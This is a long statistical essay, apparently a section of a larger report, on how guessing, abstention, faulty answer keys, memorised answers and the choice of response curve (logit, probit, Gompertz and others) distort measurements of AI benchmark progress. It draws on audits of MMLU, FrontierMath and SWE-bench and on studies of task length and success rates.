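Tempting wrong options cause the opposite error. On the heat question that Wu and Lo examined, small models gave the correct option an average probability of only 18%. If a model knew 10% of the items and got 18% of the others right, its raw score would be 26.2% and its corrected score 1.6%. The corrected log-odds would be −4.1 instead of −2.2, the log-odds of 10%. A later model that knew no more answers but guessed at random on the rest would seem to have gained 1.9 logits.

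The correction also fails when models decline to answer. On four-option items, a model that knows 40% of the answers and leaves the rest blank has the same raw score as one that knows 20% and guesses at the rest. Chance correction gives both of them 20%, which is right only for the second. Examiners have long handled this by subtracting a third of a point for each wrong answer and nothing for a blank, because wrong guesses should outnumber correct ones by three to one. The first model then scores 40% and the second 20%. This method requires separate counts of wrong and blank answers.

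Abstaining would matter most if it became more common over time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites Kalai and colleagues, who argue that current training and evaluation reward confident guessing over abstention. If a developer changed these incentives, and a model that knew 40% of the items stopped guessing at the others, its raw score would fall from 55% to 40%, a drop of 0.61 logits, even though it knew as much as before. Chance correction would increase the drop to 0.98 logits.

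### Faulty items

If 6.5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong and models score zero on those items, a rise from 90% to 99% on the other items appears as a rise from 84.2% to 92.6% on the whole benchmark. The measured gain is 0.85 logits instead of 2.40.

The rule for faulty keys mirrors the one for guessing. Let p be measured accuracy and q be accuracy on the items with correct keys. A small gain in the log-odds of q raises the log-odds of p by that gain multiplied by (1 − q)/(1 − p), the share of the answers marked wrong that are real mistakes. With 6.5% of keys wrong, this share is 63% when q is 90% but only 13% when q is 99%, because most of the answers still marked wrong are then due to faulty keys, which a better model can't fix.

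The table follows a line of models that gains exactly 1 logit a year on the sound items, for two rates of faulty items:

| Year | Accuracy on sound items | Measured accuracy, 6.5% faulty | Logits gained | Measured accuracy, 30% faulty | Logits gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 46.8% | | 35.0% | |
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.4% | 0.90 | 51.2% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 82.4% | 0.77 | 61.7% | 0.43 |
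| 3 | 95.3% | 89.1% | 0.56 | 66.7% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 91.8% | 0.32 | 68.7% | 0.09 |

Progress has not slowed in either case, but it seems to slow to about a third of its first-year pace in one and a seventh in the other. With 30% of items faulty, the log-odds cannot exceed 0.85, however good the models become.

If the share of faulty items, f, is known, dividing the score by 1 − f gives the accuracy on the sound items. But near the ceiling the result depends heavily on f, which few audits can measure to within a percentage point. A score of 92.6% becomes 99.0% if f is 6.5% and 97.4% if f is 5%, a difference of almost 1 logit. If f is 8%, the result exceeds 100%, which is impossible.

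### What audits have found

Reviewers have checked several widely used benchmarks. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts re-annotate part of MMLU. Epoch AI reviewed its own FrontierMath. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and SWE-bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In both benchmarks, models fix or extend open-source software, and hidden tests determine whether they succeed.

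| Benchmark | What the audit covered | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,700 questions, 100 chosen at random from each of 57 subjects | 6.5% of the whole benchmark (estimate) |
| FrontierMath | Tiers 1 to 4, originally 350 problems | Errors addressed in 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, chosen because a model often failed them | At least 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 public tasks, with close review of the 286 that an automated filter flagged | About 30% of the 731 (estimate) |

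These percentages can't be compared directly, because the audits chose their items differently and counted different things as faults.

The MMLU figure is the closest to an ordinary error rate. Gema and colleagues found faults in more than 9% of the 5,700 questions they sampled, but the sample gave small subjects as much weight as large ones, and adjusting for this gives 6.5%. Besides wrong keys, the faults include unclear questions, garbled options, and questions with no correct option or several. A good model may still get some of these right, so the true ceiling on accuracy is probably somewhat above 93.5%.

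The faults are also spread very unevenly across subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 sampled questions were faulty, and many had the wrong key. Removing the faulty questions raised Llama 3.1 405B's score from 57% to 93%, or by 2.3 logits. It also moved Llama from 16th place to joint first, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been first. The change in rank is less informative than the change in score, because only 43 questions were left and the two models' new scores, 93% and 91%, differ by a single question.

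FrontierMath shows how far off an early estimate of a benchmark's error rate can be. Epoch AI had second reviewers check a random subsample and estimated that roughly 1 problem in 20 had an error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark (43% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% of Tier 4, by Epoch AI's changelog). The share of wrong answer keys may be lower, because some of these problems may have had a correct answer despite other errors. Even so, an analyst who had used the first estimate to set an accuracy ceiling of 95% would have set it far too high.

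Correcting a benchmark can raise scores even when the models haven't changed. Scores rose after the June 2026 update while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts. Suppose all the problems that changed in Tier 4 had been unsolvable as written. A model that could solve 60% of sound problems would have scored 37% before the update and 60% after it, a gain of 0.93 logits. A series that joins old scores to new ones could therefore show false progress in that month. Epoch AI has rescored a selection of older models on the new version, and a trend should use only those scores.

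#### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified is the fault rate among only the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI's reviewers looked only at these problems, and any problem with impossible tests would be among them. They found faults in 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. Faults that reject correct solutions are probably much rarer among the other 362, since o3 solved those reliably.

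Most of the faults were in the tests. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

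The audit of SWE-bench Pro found some tests that were too strict and others that checked too little, so that incomplete solutions could pass. Like guessing, these lenient tests put a floor under the score instead of lowering its ceiling. Human reviewers flagged lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, while the AI agents OpenAI used for the same job flagged them in 4.1%. Overall, the humans classed 34.1% of tasks as broken and the agents 27.4%.

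A simple ceiling does not fit SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%, but the best score had already reached 80.3%. Counting the tasks with lenient tests as passable raises the ceiling only to about 75% on the human count and 77% on the agents' count. Models must therefore pass some of the other tasks that reviewers called broken. They may have guessed what the tests required, or seen the original solutions in training, or the reviewers may have been too strict. In each case, dividing scores by 0.7 would be wrong.

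### Memorised answers

Faulty keys put a ceiling on accuracy only if models can't learn the wrong answers. A model that memorises them gains points on items where a correct answer is marked wrong. If 6.5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, a model that scores 99% on the sound items and zero on the faulty ones has an overall score of 92.6%. A successor that does equally well on the sound items but reproduces half of the wrong keys scores 95.8%, a gain of 0.61 logits. If it reproduced all the wrong keys, the gain would be 2.14 logits.

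Memorisation can therefore hide the slowdown that faulty keys would otherwise produce, or make progress appear to accelerate late. A score above the audited ceiling is a warning sign of memorisation, although it may only mean that the audit counted too many faults.

Gema and colleagues found that models generally did worse on faulty MMLU questions than on sound ones, but in professional law and formal logic some did as well or better on the faulty ones. They suggest that the models had memorised the keys. This is plausible for formal logic, where many keys are wrong. It is less convincing for law, where a common fault is that the question doesn't specify American law. A model that assumes American law would choose the expected answer without having seen it.

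The evidence for SWE-bench Verified is stronger. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that later versions of the software had introduced it. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to probe models from three companies for knowledge of the benchmark, and each of them reproduced details of original solutions. Margondai and colleagues cite a separate test in which models given only a bug report located the faulty file far more often in the benchmark's repositories than in others.

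Faulty tests and memorisation together make the recent trend on SWE-bench Verified almost unreadable. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, and OpenAI described this as a slowdown. Three readings are possible:

| Assumption about the 82 faulty problems | Earlier accuracy | Later accuracy | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the faults | 74.9% | 80.9% | 0.35 |
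| Neither model solved any | 89.6% | 96.8% | 1.25 |
| Only the later model solved any, and it solved 31 | 89.6% | 89.4% | −0.03 |

The last two rows give accuracy on the 418 remaining problems. The second and third rows are extremes, and the earlier model probably solved some faulty problems too. But the same pair of scores is compatible with progress three and a half times as fast as it looked, or with no progress. We can't tell which is right from the overall scores. Rescoring both models on only the sound problems would remove the effect of the faulty tests, but not the effect of memorised solutions to sound problems.

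### Curves with a floor and a ceiling

Instead of correcting scores first, an analyst can build both errors into the curve. The *four-parameter logistic model* adds a floor, c, and a ceiling, u, to the two-parameter model:

P = c + (u − c)σ(a(θ − b))

Accuracy now runs from c to u instead of from 0 to 1. Solving for ability gives a corrected version of the log-odds:

ln((p − c)/(u − p)) = a(θ − b)

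With c = 0 and u = 1, this is the ordinary logit. The conversion Kearns used keeps the floor and sets u to 1. On a four-option test with a ceiling of 93.5%, a raw score of 90% has corrected log-odds of 2.92 and ordinary log-odds of 2.20.

Ruan and colleagues included one extra parameter of this kind in their curve for the target benchmark, a scale h that multiplies the error rate. The error can't exceed h, so h sets a floor of 1 − h on accuracy, not a ceiling. They allowed h to range from 0.8 to 1, and the best fit was 1 in most of their experiments. Their curve always permits a perfect score, so scores on a target with faulty items would depart from it near the top.

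Epoch AI's treatment of WeirdML V2 uses both a floor and a ceiling, but takes them from the benchmark's designers instead of fitting them. The rescaled score is

max(0, (p − guessing rate)/(highest achievable score − guessing rate))

For example, if guessing gives 20% and the highest achievable score is 90%, a raw score of 55% becomes 50%. Epoch AI then fitted the two-parameter model to the rescaled scores by least squares, because they are no longer simple counts of right and wrong answers. Fixing the limits in advance leaves fewer quantities to estimate, but any mistake in the limits carries over into the estimated abilities. Setting negative values to zero also removes the effect of unlucky guesses but not of lucky ones, so a model that only guesses gets a slightly positive score on average.

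Epoch AI fitted no ceilings for its mathematics index and published the study two months before the FrontierMath corrections. This may have done less harm than one would expect, because an item that every model fails is assigned a very high difficulty and then has almost no influence on the estimated abilities. Faulty items that some models get "right" by luck or memory are a bigger problem, because those successes count as evidence of ability in the fit.

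#### A fitted ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, estimated the ceiling from the scores themselves. They trained language models on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning and measured the pass rate, R, on 1,000 problems kept out of training. Their curve is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is training compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the *asymptote*, the level that R approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which half of the total gain has arrived, and B controls the steepness. This is the four-parameter logistic with ln C in place of ability, since the last fraction equals σ(B(ln C − ln C_mid)).

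Khatri and colleagues found it hard to fit A, B and C_mid together, so they tried values of A from 0.45 to 0.80 in steps of 0.005, along with 100 values of C_mid, and fitted B for each pair. In their longest run, which used 100,000 hours of processor time, they fitted the curve to the first half and closely predicted the second. The estimated asymptote was 0.645.

The result depended on the assumed curve. A power law fitted to the same half of the run gave a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 when the fit left out more of the early data. The logistic curve gave 0.645 in both cases, and the run did level off near 0.65. This is good evidence for the logistic curve in that experiment, but it also shows that two reasonable-looking curves fitted to the same scores can give ceilings 35 points apart.

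Even when the ceiling, or asymptote, is estimated well, the corrected log-odds are quite uncertain for pass rates close to it. Three repeat runs gave asymptotes within 0.015 of their average, and Khatri and colleagues suggest a margin of ±0.02. For an asymptote of 0.645, that margin gives a range of 0.625 to 0.665. Across this range, the corrected log-odds vary by 0.96 at a pass rate of 0.60, compared with 0.16 at a pass rate of 0.40.

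Unlike a ceiling caused by faulty keys, their asymptote also depends on the model and training method, and better methods raise it. Computing the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, and a much larger model reached 0.71. Measuring each method against its own asymptote would hide these improvements. A ceiling used to compare models should depend only on the benchmark, so that it is the same for all of them.

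#### Why the ceiling and slope are hard to separate

When scores are low, a lower ceiling is almost indistinguishable from a harder benchmark. With no floor, accuracy is uσ(x), where u is the ceiling and x is ability on the logit scale. For very negative x, this is close to u × e^x, or e^(x + ln u), so lowering u has the same effect as reducing x. As scores approach the middle, the lower ceiling starts to flatten the curve, but a slightly steeper slope can offset most of the flattening.

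The table compares two lines of models. The first gains 1 logit a year on a benchmark with a ceiling of 100%. The second gains 1.13 logits a year on a benchmark with a ceiling of 80%. Its starting point is chosen to match the first line as closely as possible for four years.

| Year | Ceiling 100%, 1 logit a year | Ceiling 80%, 1.13 logits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 11.7% |
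| 2 | 26.9% | 27.6% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 49.6% |
| 4 | 73.1% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 88.1% | 75.2% |
| 6 | 95.3% | 78.4% |

In the first four rows, the scores differ by at most 0.8 points. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, a single score in these rows has a standard error of 0.7 to 1.6 points, so nobody could tell the two cases apart. Two years later, the scores differ by 13 points.

An analyst who waits for scores to level off still can't tell from the scores alone whether the models or the benchmark caused it. By year 5, the second series has fallen behind a steady 1 logit a year, gaining only 0.41 logits since year 4 on the ordinary log-odds scale, but a real slowdown on a sound benchmark could produce the same scores. The analyst has to look at the items the best models still fail and check how many have a correct answer that the benchmark would accept.

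## How much depends on choosing log-odds over another curve

Corrections for guessing and faulty keys change the floor and ceiling of the logistic curve but keep its S-shape. Researchers also use other curves to convert accuracy into ability, and the choice can reverse a comparison between two rates. The main alternatives are:

- The *probit*, Φ⁻¹(p), is based on the normal distribution and stretches scores less than the logit does near 0% and 100%.
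- The *arcsine square root*, arcsin(√p), has finite ends, at 0 and 1.57. Sampling noise on this scale is about the same at every accuracy.
- A *clipped line* rises steadily with ability and stops at 0% and 100%. Between those limits, percentage points are the unit of ability.
- The *Gompertz curve*, p = exp(−e^(−x)), is an asymmetric S-curve. It is steepest at 37% accuracy and approaches 100% slowly. Its scale is −ln(−ln p).
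- The *complementary log-log curve* is the Gompertz curve turned upside down. It is steepest at 63%, and its scale is ln(−ln(1 − p)).
- The *asymmetric logit*, ln(p^v/(1 − p^v)), adds a shape parameter, v. With v = 1 it is the ordinary logit.

Suppose one group of models, A, goes from 20% to 40% on a benchmark in a year, while another, B, goes from 70% to 88%.

| Scale | Gain of group A | Gain of group B | A's gain divided by B's |
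|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points (clipped line) | 20 | 18 | 1.11 |
| Arcsine square root | 0.221 | 0.226 | 0.98 |
| Probit | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Logit | 0.98 | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| Asymmetric logit, v = 1.2 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 0.92 |
| Asymmetric logit, v = 0.7 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Gompertz | 0.56 | 1.03 | 0.55 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.83 | 0.57 | 1.46 |

Group A improved faster on two of the eight scales and group B on the other six. The four symmetric scales at the top of the table give similar results, with A's pace between 0.86 and 1.11 times B's. Asymmetry changes this ratio much more. The Gompertz curve flattens early, so climbing from 70% to 88% takes a large gain in ability. The complementary log-log curve is still near its steepest at 70%, so the same climb takes a much smaller gain.

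The difference between the groups can also vanish. On an asymmetric logit with v = 1.43, both groups gain 1.20.

### Differences that a change of scale can remove

Experimental psychologists have the same problem when they ask whether, for example, older people forget faster than younger people. They call a difference between two changes an *interaction*. *On Interpretation of Interactions* (Loftus, 1978) explained that many interactions are *removable*, meaning that a new scale can make them disappear while keeping every score in the same order. Removable interactions can't support firm conclusions about an underlying quantity such as memory or ability.

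Choosing another curve can remove the difference between groups A and B because their accuracy ranges don't overlap. An analyst can stretch the scale between 20% and 40% without changing it between 70% and 88%, and so produce any ratio between the two gains.

If one group's accuracy range contains the other's, the choice of curve doesn't change which group gained more. Suppose group A goes from 20% to 60% while group B goes from 30% to 50%. A's gain includes all of B's, plus the gains from 20% to 30% and from 50% to 60%, so A gained more on every increasing scale. A also overtakes B, since it starts behind and finishes ahead.

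When two gains overlap only partly, which one is larger depends on the scale. If A goes from 20% to 50% and B from 30% to 70%, both include the stretch from 30% to 50%, so it cancels. That leaves A's rise from 20% to 30% to compare with B's rise from 50% to 70%.

Testing more items does not solve this problem, because a difference in gains that another scale could remove can still be highly statistically significant. Significance only shows that the gains differ on the scale the analyst chose. In *On the Interpretation of Removable Interactions*, published 33 years after Loftus's paper, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012) questioned students and faculty, examined statistics textbooks and reviewed a year of articles in *Psychology and Aging*. They found that psychologists were still generally unaware of the problem.

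### What the data show about the curve

If one curve clearly fit benchmark scores better than the others, we would have a reason to prefer its scale. So far, the evidence rules out some poor choices but does not show that the logit fits best.

Ho and colleagues refitted their joint scale for 38 benchmarks with a clipped line in place of the logistic curve. The clipped line had an R² of 0.868 and the logistic curve 0.864. Their typical errors were 9.7 and 9.9 percentage points. However, two other measures of fit, AIC and BIC, favoured the logistic curve by about 18 points each, which would normally count as strong evidence. (Both measures penalise extra parameters, and lower values are better, but here the two curves had 253 parameters each.)

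The conflict probably arises because the measures were calculated from different scores. The AIC values imply a mean squared error of about 0.0051 for each curve, roughly half the errors of 0.0098 and 0.0095 in the same table. The larger errors and the R² values seem to come from scores that Ho and colleagues held out of the fit to test its predictions. If so, the logistic curve matched the fitted scores slightly better, but the clipped line predicted new scores slightly better. The two curves lead to opposite conclusions about groups A and B.

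Zeng and Papailiopoulos made a broader comparison when they built BenchPress, their tool for estimating missing benchmark scores. They combined seven transformations of the scores with twelve prediction methods, hid half of each model's known scores, and predicted the hidden scores from the rest. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 cells in their table of models and benchmarks had a score.

The best method that could fill every cell starts from the average levels of the model and the benchmark, then adds a correction based on two hidden factors. With this method, the median error, as a percentage of the true score, was:

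| Transformation | Median error |
|---|---|
| Logit | 7.77% |
| Probit | 7.80% |
| Rank within the benchmark | 8.00% |
| None | 8.25% |
| Inverse hyperbolic sine | 8.84% |
| Square root | 8.95% |
| Logarithm | 9.68% |

The logit reduced the error by about 6% compared with untransformed scores, but its lead over the probit was negligible. Measured in score points, the probit's error was slightly lower (4.62 against 4.63). The ranking also depends on the prediction method. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted each score from the most similar models, untransformed scores gave a slightly lower error than log-odds (9.33% against 9.40%).

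The three worst transformations all stretch low scores and squeeze high ones, which is evidence against counting a percentage point gained near 100% as less than one gained near 0%. The results don't show exactly how much more a point near 100% should count than one in the middle.

#### Curves over time

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to the best accuracy reached by each date on five benchmarks, treating each benchmark separately. The logistic curve had the best AIC for MMLU and GPQA Diamond, the straight line for the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, and the Gompertz curve for HumanEval, a programming test.

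The AIC scores of the logistic and Gompertz curves never differed by more than 1.3 points, too little to choose between them. The Gompertz curve for HumanEval levelled off at 104%, an impossible score. The straight line was easier to tell apart from the logistic curve, fitting 7.5 points better on MATH and 12.9 points worse on GPQA Diamond.

Each series had only seven to ten points, and the two S-curves had four parameters each. In samples this small, AIC penalizes complicated curves too little. The usual correction adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), where k is the number of parameters and n the number of points. On MMLU, with seven points, this adds 20 to each S-curve's AIC but only 3 to the straight line's, so the line would clearly have the best score. On GPQA Diamond, the correction would shrink the logistic curve's AIC lead from 12.9 to about 2.

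Even a long series could not settle the question this way, because an uneven pace of progress can hide the shape of the response curve.

#### Conclusions that barely move

Another test is to change the curve and see whether the conclusions change. Mertens and colleagues repeated their regression of MMLU-Pro scores on training compute with asymmetric logits, using shapes of 0.7 and 1.2. They chose these values in advance because the data were not rich enough to estimate the shape along with the other parameters. They describe the results as very similar, with compute, shared progress and differences between developers playing much the same roles.

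Part of the reason is that the main question is how to divide up differences in performance, and the shares hardly change if a new curve stretches all the differences by about the same amount. A comparison of two rates is more sensitive to the choice of curve. The same two shapes move group A's pace from 0.92 to 0.76 times group B's. The range of shapes is also fairly narrow. As v approaches zero, the asymmetric logit turns into the Gompertz scale, where A's pace is only 0.55 times B's.

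### Good predictions without equal units

A scale can predict scores well even if its units don't represent equal amounts of progress. The rank transformation in BenchPress, for example, replaces each score with the model's position among the models tested on that benchmark, which discards the distances between scores. A lead of 1 point and a lead of 30 points look the same if the models are next to each other in the ranking. Yet the rank transformation's median error was 4.66 points, almost the same as the logit's 4.63.

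Ranks are a poor measure of the speed of progress. If a company released ten small improvements as separate models instead of combining them in one, its latest model would climb ten places instead of one, with no more progress overall. Ranks still predicted nearly as well as the logit, so the logit's success at prediction is weak evidence that its units are equal.

#### The case against any y-axis

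Some critics go further and argue that AI capability has no good y-axis at all. They accept that a higher score usually means a better model, but measuring how much better is harder. It depends on how closely the score tracks the ability that the benchmark tests, and how closely that ability tracks what people care about, such as success at a job. Loose correlations are often enough to rank models correctly, but not to show that one improvement is twice as large as another.

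Joint models of many benchmarks are meant to strengthen the first link by assuming that every benchmark has the same response curve, apart from position and steepness. Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 73% on one benchmark, and 12%, 27% and 50% on a harder one. With a logistic curve, the gaps between successive models are equal on both benchmarks. In percentage points, the gaps are equal on the first (23 and 23) but not on the second (15 and 23). A clipped line cannot fit both benchmarks with a single set of abilities, so the logistic curve fits these data better.

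This evidence depends on the benchmarks sharing one curve. If each benchmark can have its own, any scale that keeps the three models in order will fit both sets of scores. A shared curve is doubtful in practice, because a benchmark's curve depends on its mix of easy and hard items. Without one, an analyst would have to use something like *Mokken scaling*, which assumes only that success becomes more likely as ability rises. It can put models in order but cannot measure the distances between them.

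Changes in the benchmarks add to the problem. If ability grew more slowly but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of difficulty, scores could keep rising at the old pace. A joint model can separate these two changes only by relying on the shared curve.

#### How much of the objection survives

The critics are right that benchmark scores alone can't prove that any scale has equal units, but an analyst can check whether a conclusion holds on several plausible curves. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 slowed after February 2026 on all eight scales in the table for groups A and B, by a factor ranging from 2.2 on the Gompertz scale to 7.0 on the complementary log-log scale. A scale could be designed to remove the slowdown, but it would have to stretch the top of the range far more than any of these curves do.

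The apparent speed-up between July and September fails the same check, because it shows up in logits but not in percentage points.

Defenders can also point out that a measure doesn't need perfectly equal units to be useful. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score, C, predicts METR's time horizons through the formula

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

This relationship is useful, but it doesn't show which of the two quantities measures capability in equal steps. At the frontier's pace of 0.55 units of C a year, progress is linear in C but exponential in the other quantity, which grows about 7.6-fold a year.

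### Comparisons that any increasing scale preserves

Any scale that rises with accuracy keeps models in the same order, so choosing log-odds over another such scale doesn't change which model leads, when one group overtakes another, or when a model first reaches a chosen score.

The *time lag* between two groups is more informative. It is how long after the leading group the following group first reaches a given accuracy. The lag is measured in months, so it is the same whether accuracy is expressed in points, logits or some other scale. For example, DeepSeek's Flash models reached 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in mid-October 2026, but another company's system had already scored 84.6% in February. If the two scores are comparable, DeepSeek's Flash models were at least seven and a half months behind.

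Lags at several levels also show whether a gap is growing. Suppose the leaders reach 40%, 60% and 80% in months 0, 6 and 12, and the followers reach the same scores in months 12, 21 and 30:

| Accuracy | Leaders | Followers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Month 0 | Month 12 | 12 months |
| 60% | Month 6 | Month 21 | 15 months |
| 80% | Month 12 | Month 30 | 18 months |

On any scale, the followers are falling further behind, and they took one and a half times as long as the leaders to cover the same range. But the table does not show whether the leaders' own progress was steady. They took six months for each step, and whether the step from 40% to 60% is as large as the step from 60% to 80% depends on the scale. A single series passes each level only once, so lags can't measure its acceleration.

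Lags also avoid several of the distortions that affect rates. Varied difficulty, guessing and faulty answer keys can change how accuracy relates to ability, but if they change it in the same way for both groups, equal accuracy still means equal ability. The comparison is invalid if one group has memorised answers or finds different items hard. It is also imprecise near chance and near the ceiling, where the curve is flat and a few lucky answers can shift by many months the date on which a group reaches a score.

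The choice of scale matters slightly again when an analyst estimates a date between two releases. If the best score is 55% in January and 75% in July, drawing a straight line between them in percentage points puts 65% at 3.0 months after January, while drawing it in logits puts 65% at 2.8 months. An analyst can avoid the difference by using the release date of the first model that scored at least 65%.

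#### Compute at a fixed score

The same approach works for compute. Mertens and colleagues estimated a 7.5-fold shared efficiency gain, which depends on log-odds. They also tracked the smallest amount of training compute that was enough to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro after correction for guessing. Among the main developers, it fell 50-fold, from about 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 operations. This result doesn't depend on a response curve, because the models being compared have nearly the same score (16.6% and 18.0%).

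Holding the score fixed doesn't remove the other difficulties. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the reduction was about 8,000-fold instead of 50-fold. A minimum depends on one exceptional model, so adding models can change it greatly.

Ho and colleagues had a similar experience when they looked for models that matched earlier capabilities with less compute. Across ten overlapping bands of capability, the estimated reduction in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. Each band was 0.3 units wide, or more than half a year of progress at the frontier, so the models within a band were not really equal in capability. They considered this method quite unreliable because so few models qualified.

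### Higher success rates or longer tasks

When tasks have a measured length, an analyst can describe progress by fixing the length and tracking how often models succeed, or by fixing the success rate and tracking the length of task that models can handle. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) does both with data on ordinary work.

The study took 6,648 tasks from a US government database of occupations, keeping those with enough text-based work for a language model to help. It turned these into 12,078 specific assignments, and 41 language models produced the responses. People with experience of the work rated each response from 1 to 9 and estimated how long the task would take a person. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits.

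Success fell only slowly as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, a drop of about 6.6 percentage points at the average success rate of 60%. This fits the rising tide in the paper's title, a pattern of automation in which better models make tasks of all lengths somewhat more feasible at once. In the title's other pattern, a crashing wave, success falls steeply with task length, so a small improvement in the models suddenly makes many tasks of a particular length feasible.

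Progress seems much slower by one of the two measures of pace than by the other. For the best models released between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success at a fixed task length rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year. At a fixed success rate, the length of task they could complete doubled every 2.7 months, which is about 22-fold a year.

Both figures come from the same fitted model:

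logit(success) = constant + δ × time + β × log₁₀(length)

Each year, δ is added to the log-odds at every length. To keep the success rate unchanged, log₁₀(length) must therefore rise by δ/|β| a year, and the doubling time in years is

0.301 × |β|/δ

where 0.301 is log₁₀(2). With β = −0.27, a doubling time of 2.7 months implies that δ is about 0.36 logits a year. Around a success rate of 60%, this is a gain of about 9 points a year, in line with the reported range.

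The doubling time is short because the slope is shallow. METR's data on software and research tasks have a slope of about −1.08, four times as steep, so the same gain of 0.36 logits a year would double task length every 10.8 months instead of every 2.7. If the slope were −0.027 and models gained only 0.036 logits a year, the success rate would rise by less than one percentage point a year, but task length would still double every 2.7 months. This is why Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates.

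Each measure avoids one choice of scale and leaves the other open. With a fixed success rate, an analyst doesn't have to choose between percentage points, logits and probits, but does have to decide whether going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is as much progress as going from ten hours to twenty. With a fixed task length, the analyst instead has to decide how to compare a rise in success rate from 50% to 60% with one from 80% to 90%.

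The fixed-success measure can also depend on the fitted curve. The estimated task length at 80% success never exceeded about five minutes, but most tasks in the survey took between one and ten hours, so the estimate relies on extending the curve to lengths with few observations. Forecasts of success depended less on the choice of curve. Mertens and colleagues projected success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 if the trend continued, and a complementary log-log curve gave similar figures.

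Random errors in the estimated task lengths also distort doubling times, because they flatten the slope. If they had halved it, the true doubling time would be 5.4 months, with no change in how fast success rates rose. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the estimated lengths would need a typical error of 5.5-fold to explain the whole difference from METR's slope, and they consider errors that large implausible. Smaller errors could still have shortened the estimated doubling time somewhat. In 11 of the 22 groups of occupations, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Success in those groups shows no clear relationship with task length, so a doubling time means little.
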